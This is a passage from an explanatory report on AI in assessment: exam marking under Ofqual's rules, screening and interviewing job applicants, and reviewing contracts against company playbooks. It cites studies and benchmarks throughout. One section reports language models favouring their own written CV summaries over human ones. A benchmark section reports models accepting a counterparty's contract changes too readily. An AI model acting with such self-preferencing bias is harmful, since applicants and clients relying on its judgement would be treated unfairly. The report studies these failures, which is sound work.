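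Exam boards rarely have such complete evidence about their examiners, who also use shortcuts that researchers only partly understand. Rejecting a system for failing a test that no examiner has taken would be unfair, so a board should have both the system and its examiners mark the same altered answers.

### Differences between student groups

Ofqual requires exam boards to apply their criteria consistently whoever the student is. Good overall agreement does not show that a system does this. If a system gave 50 students from one group half a mark too much and 50 from another half a mark too little, its average bias would be zero.

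Johnson and Zhang, whom Bauckham cites as finding apparent differences between racial and ethnic groups, used a method that can reveal this. They first calculated the average difference between automated and human marks for each group, then compared students whose work was of similar quality, as estimated from the human marks.

The second comparison helps to find the cause. A system that marks all excellent essays too low will take more marks from whichever group writes more of them, even if it gives equally good essays the same mark. In that case, the board should correct how the system marks excellent essays. If equally good essays from different groups still get different marks, something associated with the group, such as dialect or a second-language writer's phrasing, may be affecting the marks.

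Both comparisons assume that the human marks are fair. On routes B, C and D, a system can learn bias from its examiners and then appear unbiased because it agrees with them. Systems on routes D and E can also pick up bias from the language model's general training text, which outsiders usually can't inspect.

Evidence about language is somewhat reassuring. AlGhamdi cites a study by Grévisse (2024) in which GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Pro marked 2,288 short answers by medical students at the University of Luxembourg, nearly all in French or English. The language of the answer accounted for only 2% to 4% of the variation in marks. But this result does not show whether fluent and less fluent writers of the same language got equal marks for equal knowledge.

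### From "oxygen" to a literary essay

The evidence so far suggests that software marks most reliably where examiners can write down in advance what earns a mark. Three examples show where this becomes difficult.

The first is a science question whose answer is "oxygen". The examiner only has to match a word, which a fixed rule can also do. But a student might write "the gas that relights a glowing splint", which is correct. The rule would give this answer no marks, so someone has to review the answers that don't match.

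The second is a structured short answer. A question might ask why a puddle dries faster on a warm day, with one mark for saying that the water particles have more energy and another for saying that more of them escape from the surface. Students can word both points in many ways, so the system has to recognise paraphrases. One approach compares each new answer with answers that examiners have already marked and gives it the same mark as a close match. This has worked well for questions where marks depend on particular ideas. Examiners will argue over a few borderline phrasings, but once they settle one, they can apply the decision to every similar answer.

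The third is an essay on whether ambition destroys Macbeth. A student might argue that Macbeth is driven by fear and that his ambition is mostly his wife's. The top level of the mark scheme may require a "perceptive" argument. The examiner must decide whether this argument is perceptive or merely unusual, which depends on how well it accounts for the rest of the play. Williamson cites the assessment researchers Baird and Black, who describe this kind of marking as based on examiners' values, including those of their discipline. A longer mark scheme would not remove the need for interpretation, because nobody can list every good reading of *Macbeth* in advance.

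Software can still check parts of the essay, such as whether the quotations are accurate and how many spelling mistakes there are. An exam board could let it mark those parts and leave the argument to an examiner, though Williamson warns that dividing the marking carelessly may give credit for the same thing twice.

The length of an answer is a poor guide to whether it can be marked objectively. A two-page calculation may have criteria that anyone competent can check, while a single sentence about the tone of a poem may need interpretation. An exam board can test whether a question's criteria are objective by having several experienced examiners mark the same answers independently. If they nearly always agree, the criteria are objective enough to test a system against. If they often disagree after training, there is no single correct mark, and a system's agreement with any one examiner means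 less.

Even so, a language model's mark for a literary essay may lie well within the range that good examiners would give. But it is harder to show that the mark is right, and choosing between defensible marks is partly a choice about what the subject should reward. That is a reason for examiners to make the choice, or at least to decide which examiner's standard a model should follow.

### Ofqual's rule against AI as the sole marker

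Ofqual told exam boards in September 2023 that they may not use AI as the sole marker of students' work. In its April 2024 policy paper, Ofqual (2024) explained that its regulations require human judgement in marking decisions, and that AI marking might be biased, inaccurate or hard to explain, which could be unfair to students. English qualifications lead to about 11 million certificates a year, so Ofqual took a precautionary approach to the most important processes.

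The requirement for human judgement comes from Ofqual's definition of an assessor as "a person who undertakes marking or the review of marking", quoted in Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners' work* (2023). Gateway, which awards qualifications, explains that the requirement also covers work that schools and colleges mark for it. In January slides for exams officers, Ofqual (2026) applied the requirement to every component of a qualification, including coursework.

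Good evidence could resolve the concerns about bias and accuracy, and the 2024 paper calls for more of it. But Ofqual's regulations require the marker to be "a person", so Ofqual would have to change them before an AI system could mark alone, however good the evidence was.

The rule does not cover all automatic marking. The 2024 paper excludes systems that follow marking tables set by human experts and cannot adapt beyond them. Route A fits this description, so a scanner can still mark a multiple-choice exam. Routes C, D and E clearly count as AI. Route B is less clear. Its formula stays fixed after training, but it comes from data, not from a table an expert wrote.

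It is also unclear how much a person must do. Williamson writes that using AI as the "sole or primary marker" would break the current rules, so having an examiner merely approve the AI's marks is probably not enough, but the paper does not specify what would be. Texas has gone further than England by letting software mark most written answers in its state tests, with people marking a selection.

Ofqual takes a similar view of remote invigilation, where candidates are supervised by camera while they take an exam elsewhere. In December 2023 it told exam boards that using AI as the only invigilator was "unlikely to be compliant", because human involvement is currently the best way to detect cheating and ensure the work is the student's own. This is less absolute than the rule on marking, and Ofqual promised to keep it under review.

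Ofqual published an updated version of the policy on 16 July 2026 in response to a request from three ministers, including the business secretary. The update puts more emphasis on innovation and growth but keeps the same five objectives: fairness, validity, security, public confidence and innovation. Ofqual states in its announcement that "our regulatory approach remains the same", and BATOD's *Update to Ofqual's approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence* passes the announcement on to teachers of deaf children. The assessment company RM also concludes, in *The implications of Ofqual's AI policy update for digital assessment*, that invigilation by AI alone is still incompatible with the rules. RM sells both AI marking and remote invigilation, so it has no obvious interest in reading the rules strictly.

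Ofqual encourages the use of AI to support and check human marking. Software can look for unusual answers that need an experienced examiner, or mark every script separately so that a senior examiner can look at those where its mark differs widely from the first examiner's. Exam boards normally have too little time and money for a second examiner to mark everything. If an AI system marked 100,000 scripts alongside the examiners and 5% showed a large difference, senior examiners would have 5,000 scripts to re-mark. Repeated differences on one examiner's scripts could also show that the examiner needs more training before marking the rest.

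This use carries less risk than AI marking alone, because a person has already marked each script and a false alarm wastes only a senior examiner's time. It will miss errors that the examiner and the AI share, such as a tendency to reward length. The board also needs to monitor whose scripts the system flags. If the AI misreads second-language writers more often, senior examiners will review their scripts more often than other students' and will need enough confidence to reject the AI's mark when it is wrong.

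## Scoring and interviewing job applicants

An employer has to estimate how well an applicant will do a job they have not started, whereas an examiner marks an essay that a student has already written. Software can reliably do the simple checking involved in assessing applicants, but the rest is prediction, which is much harder to validate. A single fit score often combines the two.

### From application to shortlist

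Suppose a bus company receives 2,000 applications for 50 driving jobs. Its screening software first *parses* each application, turning the CV and form into fields such as employers, dates and qualifications. A mistake in this preprocessing affects every later step. If the parser reads "2016–2024" as "2016–2020", the applicant's record loses four years of experience.

The software then applies *knockout questions* and rejects anyone who gives the wrong answer. An applicant must have a bus licence and the right to work in the country. Documents can prove both, so a fixed rule works well, though somebody still has to inspect them. But the employer can only take the applicant's word that they are willing to work early shifts.

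The company may then give applicants a test, such as spotting hazards in a video. The test is job-related if it measures something drivers need to do. Software can mark it against an answer key, but the company needs further evidence that people with high marks drive more safely.

The fit score may combine all this with predictions, such as how likely the applicant is to stay for a year. Two applicants might both score 70, one with an excellent test result and a history of changing jobs, the other with a poor test result and a steady career. A manager who sees only the 70 cannot tell them apart. In *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, a review of recruitment software, Zhao and Wei (2026) likewise object that one "AI match score" can cover several different questions, including whether someone meets the requirements and whether they would respond to an offer.

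Finally, the software ranks applicants by score and shortlists, say, the top 200. If applicant 200 scores 71.2 and applicant 201 scores 71.1, only applicant 200 gets an interview, although the difference is probably smaller than the error in the scores.

| Step | Example | Kind of criterion | How the employer can verify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parsing | Dates of past jobs | None, only preparation | Compare the fields with the CV |
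| Knockout questions | Licence, work permit | Checkable fact | Inspect the document |
| Test | Spotting hazards | Job-related test | Check the marking, then compare results with later driving |
| Fit score | Likely length of stay | Prediction, often mixed with facts and test results | Follow up applicants, including some with low scores |
| Ranking and shortlist | Place in the top 200 | Comparison based on the score | Interview some applicants from below the cut |

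### Why a prediction is harder to validate than a check

If the software wrongly records that an applicant has no licence, the applicant can prove the mistake by showing it. There is no comparable proof that a rejected applicant would have been a good driver, because the employer observes the performance only of the people it hired. This problem is known as *selective observation*.

Suppose 40 of the bus company's 50 new drivers do well, a success rate of 80%. The company's records would be the same whether 10% or 70% of the other 1,950 applicants would have done well. At 10%, the selection was excellent, but at 70%, choosing drivers at random would have worked nearly as well.

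Comparing scores among the 50 drivers does not solve the problem because they all scored highly. Their scores differ little, so even a useful score may show only a weak relationship with performance. The company would learn more by hiring some randomly chosen applicants with low scores. It can do this safely if it waives only the score requirement and still requires the licence and the driving test, but it has to accept that some of these hires may perform badly.

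The employer also has to decide what counts as success. Hiring tools often learn from past employees' performance, as the economist Mitchell Hoffman explains in Analysis Group's *The Hiring Revolution*. A model trained on the ratings of supervisors who underrate women will repeat the bias, as marking systems trained on biased examiners do. It may still appear accurate, because the same supervisors will rate the people it selects.

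Hoffman's research used length of employment as one measure of a worker's quality. It found that workers hired after firms introduced job tests stayed longer, and that managers who often hired against the test recommendations tended to get workers who left sooner. This measure avoids relying on a supervisor's opinion, but good workers sometimes leave for better jobs. People from a group that a workplace treats badly may also leave sooner, and a model trained on length of employment could then mark down new applicants from that group.

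Some systems learn from recruiters' clicks or past shortlists. Zhao and Wei warn that such data reflect how prominently the software displayed an applicant as well as the applicant's qualifications. Recruiters click on people at the top of a list partly because they are at the top, so a model trained on clicks partly learns to repeat the earlier ranking. None of the 40 works that Zhao and Wei coded established that a system could safely make final employment decisions.

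### An experiment with AI interviewers

An employer can also use AI to collect information about applicants and leave the evaluation to people. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, tested this with PSG Global Solutions, which recruits entry-level customer service workers in the Philippines. Between March and June 2025, the firm received 70,884 applications, of which 67,056 were eligible. The experiment randomly assigned 40,103 of these to an interview with an AI voice agent and 13,557 to one with a human recruiter. The remaining 13,396 applicants could choose between the two.

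The AI agent told applicants that it was an AI, followed the same interview guide as the recruiters, and asked follow-up questions. Applicants then took a language and analytical test. In every case, a human recruiter reviewed the interview and test results and decided whether to make an offer.

| Share of all applications in the group | Human interviewer | AI interviewer | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
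| Received a job offer | 8.70% | 9.73% | 12% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% | 18% |
| Still employed after one month | 4.62% | 5.42% | 17% |

These results surprised the firm's recruiters. In a survey, 61% had expected the AI's interviews to be worse and 48% had expected lower retention.

The AI group's higher offer rate does not seem to mean that recruiters lowered their standards. Among applicants who accepted an offer, about 73% of the AI group started work, compared with 69% of the human group. Of those who started, 82% in each group were still there a month later, so the whole gain came before the first day of work.

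Interview transcripts suggest one reason for the difference. The AI covered an average of 6.8 topics from the guide, compared with 5.5 for recruiters. Recruiters more often ended an interview early because the applicant did not meet a requirement. However, 5% of the AI's interviews ended because the applicant did not want to talk to an AI, and 7% because the system broke down.

Another possible reason is that the experiment changed two things at once. Recruiters evaluated their own interviews, whereas the AI's interviews went to a recruiter who had not spoken to the applicant. Some of the benefit may therefore come from separating the interviewer from the evaluator, which an employer could do without AI. Recruiters also knew which interviews the AI had held. They gave these interviews higher scores but put less weight on those scores, and more on the language test, when deciding whom to hire.

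This division of work also moved the delay to the human step, after the interview. Among successful applicants who applied remotely, the median time from interview to offer was 6.7 days after an AI interview and 2.6 days after a human one. The whole process took a median of 22 days with the AI and 19 without it, though that difference could be due to chance.

Among applicants who could choose their interviewer and did, 78% picked the AI. They had somewhat lower test scores than those who picked a person. In a survey of applicants, about 3% of those interviewed by the AI reported gender discrimination, compared with 6% of those interviewed by a recruiter.

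The experiment is good evidence that AI can collect information for a human decision in this kind of hiring, but not that AI should make the decision, because the AI never decided whom to hire. The jobs were also unusual, with short, structured interviews and very high staff turnover. Jabarian cautions in Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* that the technology probably suits high-volume, structured roles best. One month is a short time to judge an employee, though Jabarian and Henkel (2026) report in a revised version of the paper that the workers hired after AI interviews were no less productive. Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at the recruitment firm after the study ended.

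Other employers give AI more of the evaluation. *Better Together* (2025) describes a field experiment in which some recruiters saw only CVs and CV scores, while others also saw an AI-written report on a structured AI interview. Recruiters with the report chose candidates with weaker CV scores but stronger AI-assessed skills. The two measures evidently capture different things, so a cut-off based on CV scores may remove people who would have interviewed well. Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, study a further step, in which applicants record answers without an interviewer and AI assesses them.

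### Bias in language models that rate CVs

Researchers can test a model for bias by giving it two applications that differ only in the applicant's name. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) used this test on 14 language models, with real advertisements for entry-level jobs in the US. Each model assessed 24,024 pairs of invented candidates, one with a distinctively Black name and one with a distinctively White name, and answered yes or no on whether to invite each candidate to a telephone interview.

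GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only model from 2023, accepted only the White-named candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black-named candidate in 443, a difference of 510, or 2.1% of all pairs. An earlier field experiment with applications to 108 large American companies found a gap of 1.6 percentage points in the same direction, so the model was about as biased as human employers.

Of the 13 newer models, nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3 percentage points, and four showed no clear difference. The pattern for gender was similar. GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured men by 1.9 points, while 10 of the 12 newer models tested favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. GPT-5.4 mini, released in March 2026, showed no clear gap on race or gender.

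A small average gap can hide many decisions that depend on the applicant's name. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, gave different answers to the two candidates in 3,643 pairs, or 15% of the total. Most of these differences cancelled out, leaving an average gap of 3 points, but that does not help an applicant who loses an interview because of their name.

The wording of a job advertisement can also affect applicants' scores. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports on six models that anyone can download. "Agentic" language, which stresses qualities such as assertiveness, lowered scores for women. Language that implicitly excludes some groups lowered scores for non-White candidates. On a scale where 0 means no difference and 1 is the maximum, the effects were 0.31 for women and 0.65 to 0.76 for non-White candidates.

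These results look very different from those of Gao and colleagues, but the study designs also differ. The models in the advertisement study received an explicit label for the candidate's demographic group, and a further test identified that label as the main cause of the bias. An employer should therefore remove such labels, then test its chosen model on its own advertisements.

Language models may also prefer their own writing. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) took 2,245 CVs that people had written before AI writing tools became common. They had language models write a new opening summary for each CV, based on the rest of it, and then asked each model to choose between its own summary and the human-written one for the same person.

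After adjusting for measurable features of the writing, such as length and tone, Xu and colleagues found that the larger models chose their own text more often than the human's, a bias of 67 to 82 percentage points. OpenAI's GPT-4o, with a bias of 82 points, would choose its own version about 91% of the time and the human version 9%. The three models that were compared with human judges often chose their own summary even when the judges preferred the human one.

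Xu and colleagues also simulated shortlists in 24 occupations by asking a model to pick four of ten CVs. Applicants whose summary came from the same model were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist. The effect in real hiring may be smaller. In the main experiment, the models saw two summaries without a job description, so they had little besides style to judge, whereas real applicants also differ in experience. The study also used only models from 2024 or earlier.

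Telling GPT-4o to ignore whether a person or an AI wrote the text cut its bias from 82% to 61%. Adding two small models and taking a majority vote cut it to 30%. But the two small models can outvote the large one, and Xu and colleagues measured only the reduction in bias, not whether the panel chose better applicants. An employer would need to check both the bias and the quality of the panel's choices. An audit that compares results only by race and sex would not detect this authorship bias.

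### Comparing selection rates between groups

Employers usually cannot send matched pairs of real people through their system, so they compare how often each group passes. The *selection-rate ratio* is one group's pass rate divided by the pass rate of the most successful group. Suppose 60 of 200 applicants pass in one group and 36 of 180 in another:

- First group: 60 / 200 = 30%
- Second group: 36 / 180 = 20%
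- Selection-rate ratio: 20% / 30% ≈ 0.67

Under the US *four-fifths guideline*, part of the 1978 federal guidelines on employee selection, a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of *adverse impact*, meaning that a procedure disadvantages one group in practice. In this example, eight more people from the second group would have to pass to bring the ratio above 0.8.

A ratio of 0.67 does not prove discrimination, because fewer people in the second group may have had a bus licence. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), writes in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that any screening device should be judged by whether it measures what the job requires. The bus company can easily justify the gap if the licence requirement causes it. If predicted length of stay causes it, the company needs evidence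 that the prediction is accurate, which is hard to get because of selective observation.

The same ratio can be much stronger evidence when researchers have ruled out other explanations. In a 2004 experiment that Gao and colleagues describe, researchers sent fictitious CVs to employers in Boston and Chicago. The CVs with White-sounding names got 50% more callbacks than the others, which is also a ratio of 0.67. The researchers had assigned the names at random, so the names must have caused the gap.

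The number of applicants matters too. If both groups in the bus company's example were equally likely to pass, a gap this large would arise by luck about one time in 40. If 6 of 20 people passed in one group and 4 of 20 in the other, the ratio would still be 0.67, but luck could easily explain the gap.

A ratio above 0.8 also does not show that a system is fair. If two groups of 10,000 applicants have pass rates of 30% and 25%, the ratio is 0.83, but a gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. A bias as large as GPT-3.5 Turbo's might lower one group's pass rate from 30% to 28% while the other's stays at 30%, a ratio of 0.93. A test with matched applications can detect this bias, but the ratio would still meet the four-fifths guideline. Ratios also multiply across steps, so a knockout stage and a fit score that each have a ratio of 0.85 produce an overall ratio of about 0.72.

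The calculation leaves out people who never applied. In the advertisement study, exclusionary wording also led models playing non-White job seekers to express less interest in the job. London Business School's *Why we still need human insight when hiring* describes research by Isabel Fernández-Mateo, which finds that frequent rejection makes people, particularly women, less likely to apply again.

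The EEOC plans to rescind the 1978 guidelines, and its agenda projected final action in November 2026, according to the National Law Review. The Justice Department concluded in June that the guidelines were unconstitutional (Knappenberger, 2026, *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*). Employers can still use the ratio to decide which steps of their process to investigate.

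### Performance ratings, promotion and dismissal

Employers have far more information about their workers than about applicants, but it also mixes records with judgement. A bus driver's late arrivals, completed routes and passenger complaints are records, and software can count them. Whether the driver was careless or stuck behind an accident is a judgement, and so is a rating such as "exceeds expectations", even if the personnel system stores it as a number.

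Software can check a promotion candidate's length of service and required certificates. Judging whether a good driver will manage a depot well means predicting performance in a different job, and the employer will see how that turns out only for the people it promotes.

Dismissal often starts from a record of attendance or performance. In Jabarian and Henkel's experiment, employers dismissed workers mainly for excessive absence or failed performance checks. Software can count absences accurately, but a person still has to judge whether the worker had a good reason, whether colleagues with similar records kept their jobs, and whether a warning would be enough. The worker may know facts that the record leaves out, as in the earlier example of the broken warehouse scanner, so the employer should show them the record and ask for an explanation before anyone decides.

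## Checking contracts against a company's standard terms

A company can usually tell whether a clause meets its standard terms, because it wrote those terms itself, whereas an employer can seldom prove that a rejected applicant would have done the job badly. If the company accepts only English or Irish law, for example, anyone who reads the contract can check which law governs it. Deciding what to do when a clause falls short is harder, because companies often have good reasons to sign a contract that doesn't meet their standard terms.

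### A liability cap, step by step

Suppose a company is buying software for £20,000 a month. The contract contains a *liability cap*, which limits how much the supplier must pay if it breaks the contract and causes a loss. In the company's playbook, the preferred cap is 24 months' fees (£480,000) and the lowest acceptable one, the *fallback position*, is 12 months' fees (£240,000). The supplier offers 6 months' fees (£120,000). A playbook review then has five steps:

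1. **Identify the clause.** The software looks for the cap, which may be under a vague heading such as "General", and for any definition that affects its size. If it misses the clause, the other steps never happen.
2. **Compare it with the playbook.** One method, which *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2025) describes, splits a company's template into key concepts, then has a language model judge whether the contract contains each one and find the passage that supports the answer. Here the comparison is simple, since 6 is less than 12.
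3. **Flag the difference.** A useful warning quotes the clause and gives the amount at stake. After a large loss, the company would recover £120,000 less than under its fallback position.
4. **Propose wording.** The software changes "six" to "twelve" and adds a short explanation for the supplier.
5. **Pass it on.** If the supplier refuses, the contract goes to someone who may accept the risk, such as the finance director.

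Even the second step can go wrong. Suppose the supplier agrees to a liability cap equal to "the fees paid in the 12 months before the claim". If the supplier's software fails in the second month, the company may have paid only £20,000, so that is all it can recover. A check that looks only for the number 12 would pass this clause. The playbook should therefore specify fees *payable* over 12 months, or a minimum sum.

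### Questions the playbook cannot answer

| Question about the cap | Where the answer comes from |
|---|---|
| How many months' fees does it cover? | The clause and its definitions |
| Is it below the fallback position? | The playbook |
| Do any losses fall outside it? | The rest of the contract |
| Would the supplier agree to 12 months? | How much each side needs the deal |
| Is it worth an argument? | The business relationship |
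| Would a lower price make up for it? | An estimate of likely losses, and the company's appetite for risk |

Competent reviewers should agree on the first three answers. They may reasonably disagree on the others.

For example, the supplier might offer a 5% discount if the company accepts the lower cap. The discount saves £12,000 a year, but the lower cap costs the company £120,000 if it suffers a loss of £240,000 or more. Ignoring smaller losses, the discount is worth taking on average if the chance of such a loss is below 10% a year. But a small company that could not survive losing £120,000 might sensibly refuse the discount even if the chance were only 2%.

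An AI system could estimate the chance of a large loss, perhaps better than the finance director, but the company still has to choose how much risk to take. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a test of AI systems that review contracts, represents this choice by pairing each of 50 contracts with one of four company policies, such as "risk-averse" or "vendor-standard". The policy determines which rules apply. The system must also list any clauses too ambiguous to rule on.

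A company can turn some of these judgements into checks by making them in advance. It might decide to accept a cap of 6 months' fees whenever the contract is worth less than £30,000 a year and the supplier handles no personal data. People then make the judgement when they write the rule, much as examiners do when they write a multiple-choice question. The £240,000-a-year software contract would still go to the finance director.

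### How well AI finds problems

*Better Call GPT, Comparing Large Language Models Against Lawyers* (Martin, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2024) describes an early test of playbook review. Six language models, a group of junior lawyers and a group of outsourced reviewers used the same checklist to review ten real procurement contracts from the United States and New Zealand. Senior lawyers also reviewed the contracts, and their majority view served as the answer key. The table shows the results for the best model, a November 2023 version of GPT-4. The F-score combines recall and precision into one number, with a maximum of 1.

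| Reviewer | Recall | Precision | F-score for finding issues | F-score for locating them in the contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 91.0% | 83.5% | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| Outsourced reviewers | 82.3% | 93.3% | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| Junior lawyers | 84.5% | 87.6% | 0.86 | 0.67 |

GPT-4 missed fewer issues than the human reviewers but raised more false alarms. It took under five minutes and cost 25 cents per contract, compared with 56 minutes and $74 for a junior lawyer. These figures leave out the time someone would need to check GPT-4's work.

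The study was small, and its authors worked for Onit, a company that sells legal software. The answer key is also less reliable than it looks, because the senior lawyers were less consistent than the junior lawyers, scoring 0.72 against 0.77 on a scale where 1 means complete consistency. When a model's answer differed from the majority's, it may sometimes have matched the answer of a senior lawyer who had been outvoted.

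Models have since become much better at legal reasoning. Leodex's *Stanford Study* reports on research from June 2026 in which AI systems and 16 law professors answered 40 questions on contract law. The AI answers won about 75% of nearly 3,000 blind comparisons. Reviewers flagged 3.5% of the AI answers as potentially harmful, compared with 12.1% of the professors'.

However, knowing contract law is different from reading a long contract carefully. Before a contract is signed, lawyers "scrub" it for drafting errors, such as a misused defined term or a reference to the wrong clause. *ContractScrub*, presented at a machine-learning conference in 2026, tests whether models can find these errors in contracts that experienced lawyers wrote for the purpose. According to *Thomson*, it has 3,014 items across 44 contracts. Only one leading model had an average recall above 60% across the nine types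 of error, even though these errors are about as objective as contract review gets, since the contract's own definitions and numbering settle what is correct.

Models also struggle to work out what a clause means for a particular client. In a Japanese test from *XLaw-JP-27B* (2026), a model is given a business scenario and one clause from the other side, and must identify risks and negotiation points and revise the clause. An AI judge compares the answer with three to six points from an official commentary that lawyers supervised. The paper's small model covered 24% of the points, about half as many as Anthropic's much larger Claude Opus. It did worst on clauses tilted against the client. Training it to spot planted problems did not help much, because the commentary emphasised consequences specific to start-ups, such as whether a clause would hinder a later sale of the company.

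### Rewriting clauses and negotiating

Tests that measure both finding problems and fixing them give different results for each skill. Vals AI's *Vals Legal AI Report*, published in February 2025, compared commercial legal tools with lawyers who did not know they were in a study. The best tool scored 75.1% at extracting information from documents, and the lawyers scored 71.1%. The lawyers scored 79.7% at *redlining*, which means marking changes on a contract or analysing the other side's changes, and the tool Vincent AI scored 53.6%.

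The report gives two scores for the other redlining tool, Harvey: 65.0% in a table and 59.4% in the text. The lower one is probably right, because the score is the share of 69 checks passed. Passing 41 gives 59.4%, but no whole number of checks gives 65.0%. The test used only 20 questions and an AI judge, so the exact scores matter less than the pattern. Vals AI tested both products' general assistants instead of their dedicated redlining features.

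The tools did well at explaining the difference between two short passages. They did badly at amending a liability clause to meet several requirements at once. Most often they inserted the standard text without adapting it to the rest of the contract. In another task, someone had added one clause on page 11 of a licence agreement. The lawyers found it easily, but Harvey also listed many changes that nobody had made, and Vincent AI could not distinguish the new text from the old.

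A proposed clause can also read well but be wrong. *Beyond Accuracy and Surface Fluency* (2026) warns that an AI-drafted liability cap may leave out exceptions the law requires. In England, for instance, a business cannot limit its liability for death or injury caused by its negligence. A manager who isn't a lawyer may not notice that the exception is missing.

The most realistic test so far is RedlineBench, which the law firm Crosby and the AI data company micro1 released in June 2026, as Artificial Lawyer's *Crosby Starts Contract Benchmark, Launches Agent Research Group* (2026) reported. It simulates three four-turn negotiations over software contracts between a start-up and larger companies. At each turn, the model receives the current contract and its own side's playbook, but not the other side's, and edits the contract. Three AI judges then compare its edits with criteria that lawyers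 wrote while negotiating the same deals.

| Model | Overall | First turn | Later turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 50.5% | 30.3% | 55–59% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47.3% | 22.6% | 54–59% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 45.1% | 21.9% | 51–56% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 44.4% | 17.9% | 50–59% |

The models did worst on the first turn, when they had to decide which issues in an unmarked contract were worth raising. The lawyers also agreed most on this turn, including on the liability cap in one of the deals, so differences in the lawyers' taste do not explain the low scores.

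The models also accepted the other side's changes too often. They accepted 80% to 99% of the changes the lawyers would have accepted, but pushed back on only 6% to 50% of those the lawyers would have pushed back on. If a supplier changes "twelve" to "six", a model with this tendency may well accept the change, even when it has been given the playbook. A fixed rule that compares the two numbers would not accept it, which is another reason to let a rule decide whether a clause complies, as in PolicyGuard.

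The models' edits were also three to five times as long as the lawyers', which averaged 101 characters. A supplier who sees a whole paragraph rewritten has to reread all of it and may reopen points that both sides had settled.

These scores don't show how far the models are behind lawyers, because no lawyer took the test. Another lawyer with a different negotiating style might also have scored well below 100%. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models.

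### Clauses that change one another

A contract can pass every check in a playbook and still be a bad deal. Suppose the supplier accepts a liability cap of 12 months' fees, or £240,000, but a clause 20 pages later makes small refunds the company's "sole remedy" if the software stops working. The cap meets the playbook, and the refund clause may too, but together they prevent the company from recovering anything close to £240,000 for the most likely kind of failure.

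Clauses can also interact in the company's favour. If a separate clause makes the supplier fully liable for data breaches, a cap of 6 months' fees matters less than it first appears. *A Universal Cliff and a Design Fingerprint* (2026) uses a similar conflict to test whether AI can find contradictions between distant sections. One section of a software licence caps an indemnity (a promise to cover certain losses), and another makes an uncapped exception for data breaches. Neither section is wrong on its own. The test also includes versions of each document without contradictions, to catch a system that reports them everywhere.

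Playbook software can miss such conflicts because of how people set it up. Martin and colleagues told their models to "treat each check independently", which helps a model answer every item on a checklist but discourages it from connecting them. Their good results are therefore little evidence of how well the models handle interactions between clauses. *Better Call CLAUSE* (2025) lists other kinds of conflict that a clause-by-clause check may miss, such as two definitions of the same term or different deadlines for the same obligation.

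Lawyers deal with this partly by looking through the whole document again. In interviews for *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (2025), one lawyer described checking a colleague's report by comparing each sentence with the relevant part of the contract, searching for keywords elsewhere, and then scrolling through the whole contract. A company can ask a model to look through the whole contract in a second pass, with a specific question such as "which other clauses change how much the supplier would pay?" It should test this pass separately, since a good score on single clauses does not show that the second pass works.

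### What lawyers have to check

In the United States, lawyers who use AI have professional duties that other employees do not. The American Bar Association (ABA), the main national association of lawyers, issued its first formal opinion on generative AI, Formal Opinion 512, in July 2024. ABA Journal's *Report from Governmental Affairs* notes that courts treat such opinions as persuasive when they interpret state rules. To be competent under the opinion, lawyers must reasonably understand what a tool can and cannot do. Those who manage or supervise others must also set policies and make sure staff are trained.

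Under the opinion, how much checking is appropriate depends on the tool and the task. In one example, a lawyer who uses AI to summarise many long contracts need not read them all if an earlier test on a smaller set showed that the summaries were accurate. However, a lawyer may not leave work that needs professional judgement entirely to the tool.

Later guidance keeps the same principles but covers AI agents in more depth, since they carry out a series of steps with little human help and systems need more oversight as they do more alone. The Alabama State Bar's *Artificial Intelligence Use Best Practices Under Existing Professional Conduct Rules* concludes that existing duties apply to AI use and that AI creates no new ones. The State Bar of California's *Practical Guidance for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is more specific. Lawyers must not let an agent make "substantive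 legal determinations" or represent a client without meaningful supervision and review, and they must keep control of strategic decisions.

Conceding the cap in return for a discount is a strategic decision, but correcting "six" to "twelve" according to a written rule hardly is. Sending either edit to the supplier without review is riskier under the California guidance, because the system is then sending messages on the client's behalf.

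California's guidance also makes lawyers responsible for "reviewing and approving all outputs", which is hard to reconcile with the ABA's example of testing a sample. The state bar's ethics committee has proposed changes to the binding rules as well, but LawNext's *California Bar Proposes Rule Requiring Lawyers to Verify Every AI Output* (2026) described them in May as far from final. If California adopts a strict version, its lawyers will gain much less from AI review than their clients might, because the clients' staff can use the same software without being bound by lawyers' rules.

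### Who may accept the risk

A company normally decides whether to accept a contract's risks, however well its lawyer has reviewed it. Under the ABA's model rules, which most states have adopted in some form, a lawyer must follow the client's decisions about the objectives of the work. The lawyer can advise the company to refuse a cap of 6 months' fees, but the company can still sign if it understands the advice and wants the software.

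A company has to settle who decides on its behalf, and many do so with a written schedule of signing limits. A department manager might sign contracts worth up to £50,000, and the finance director those worth up to £500,000. Such limits often depend only on price, which can be a mistake. A £10,000 contract in which the company accepts unlimited liability could cost it far more than a £400,000 contract with a sensible cap on liability. The schedule should therefore also cover departures from the playbook.

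These limits are internal, and the supplier may never see them. In English and American law, a company may be bound by a contract if it led the supplier to reasonably believe that a manager had authority to sign, even if the manager did not. This is called *apparent authority*. The company can discipline the manager, but it still has to honour the contract.

### Contracts that nobody reviewed

The law treats what software does as the act of whoever uses it, because software is not a legal person and cannot be given authority in the way a manager can.

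The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model statute that every US state except New York has adopted, allows two automated systems to form a contract even if no person knew of their actions or reviewed the terms. It protects an individual who makes a mistake while dealing with an automated system that gave them no chance to correct it, but this protection doesn't extend to a company whose own system accepts a bad clause.

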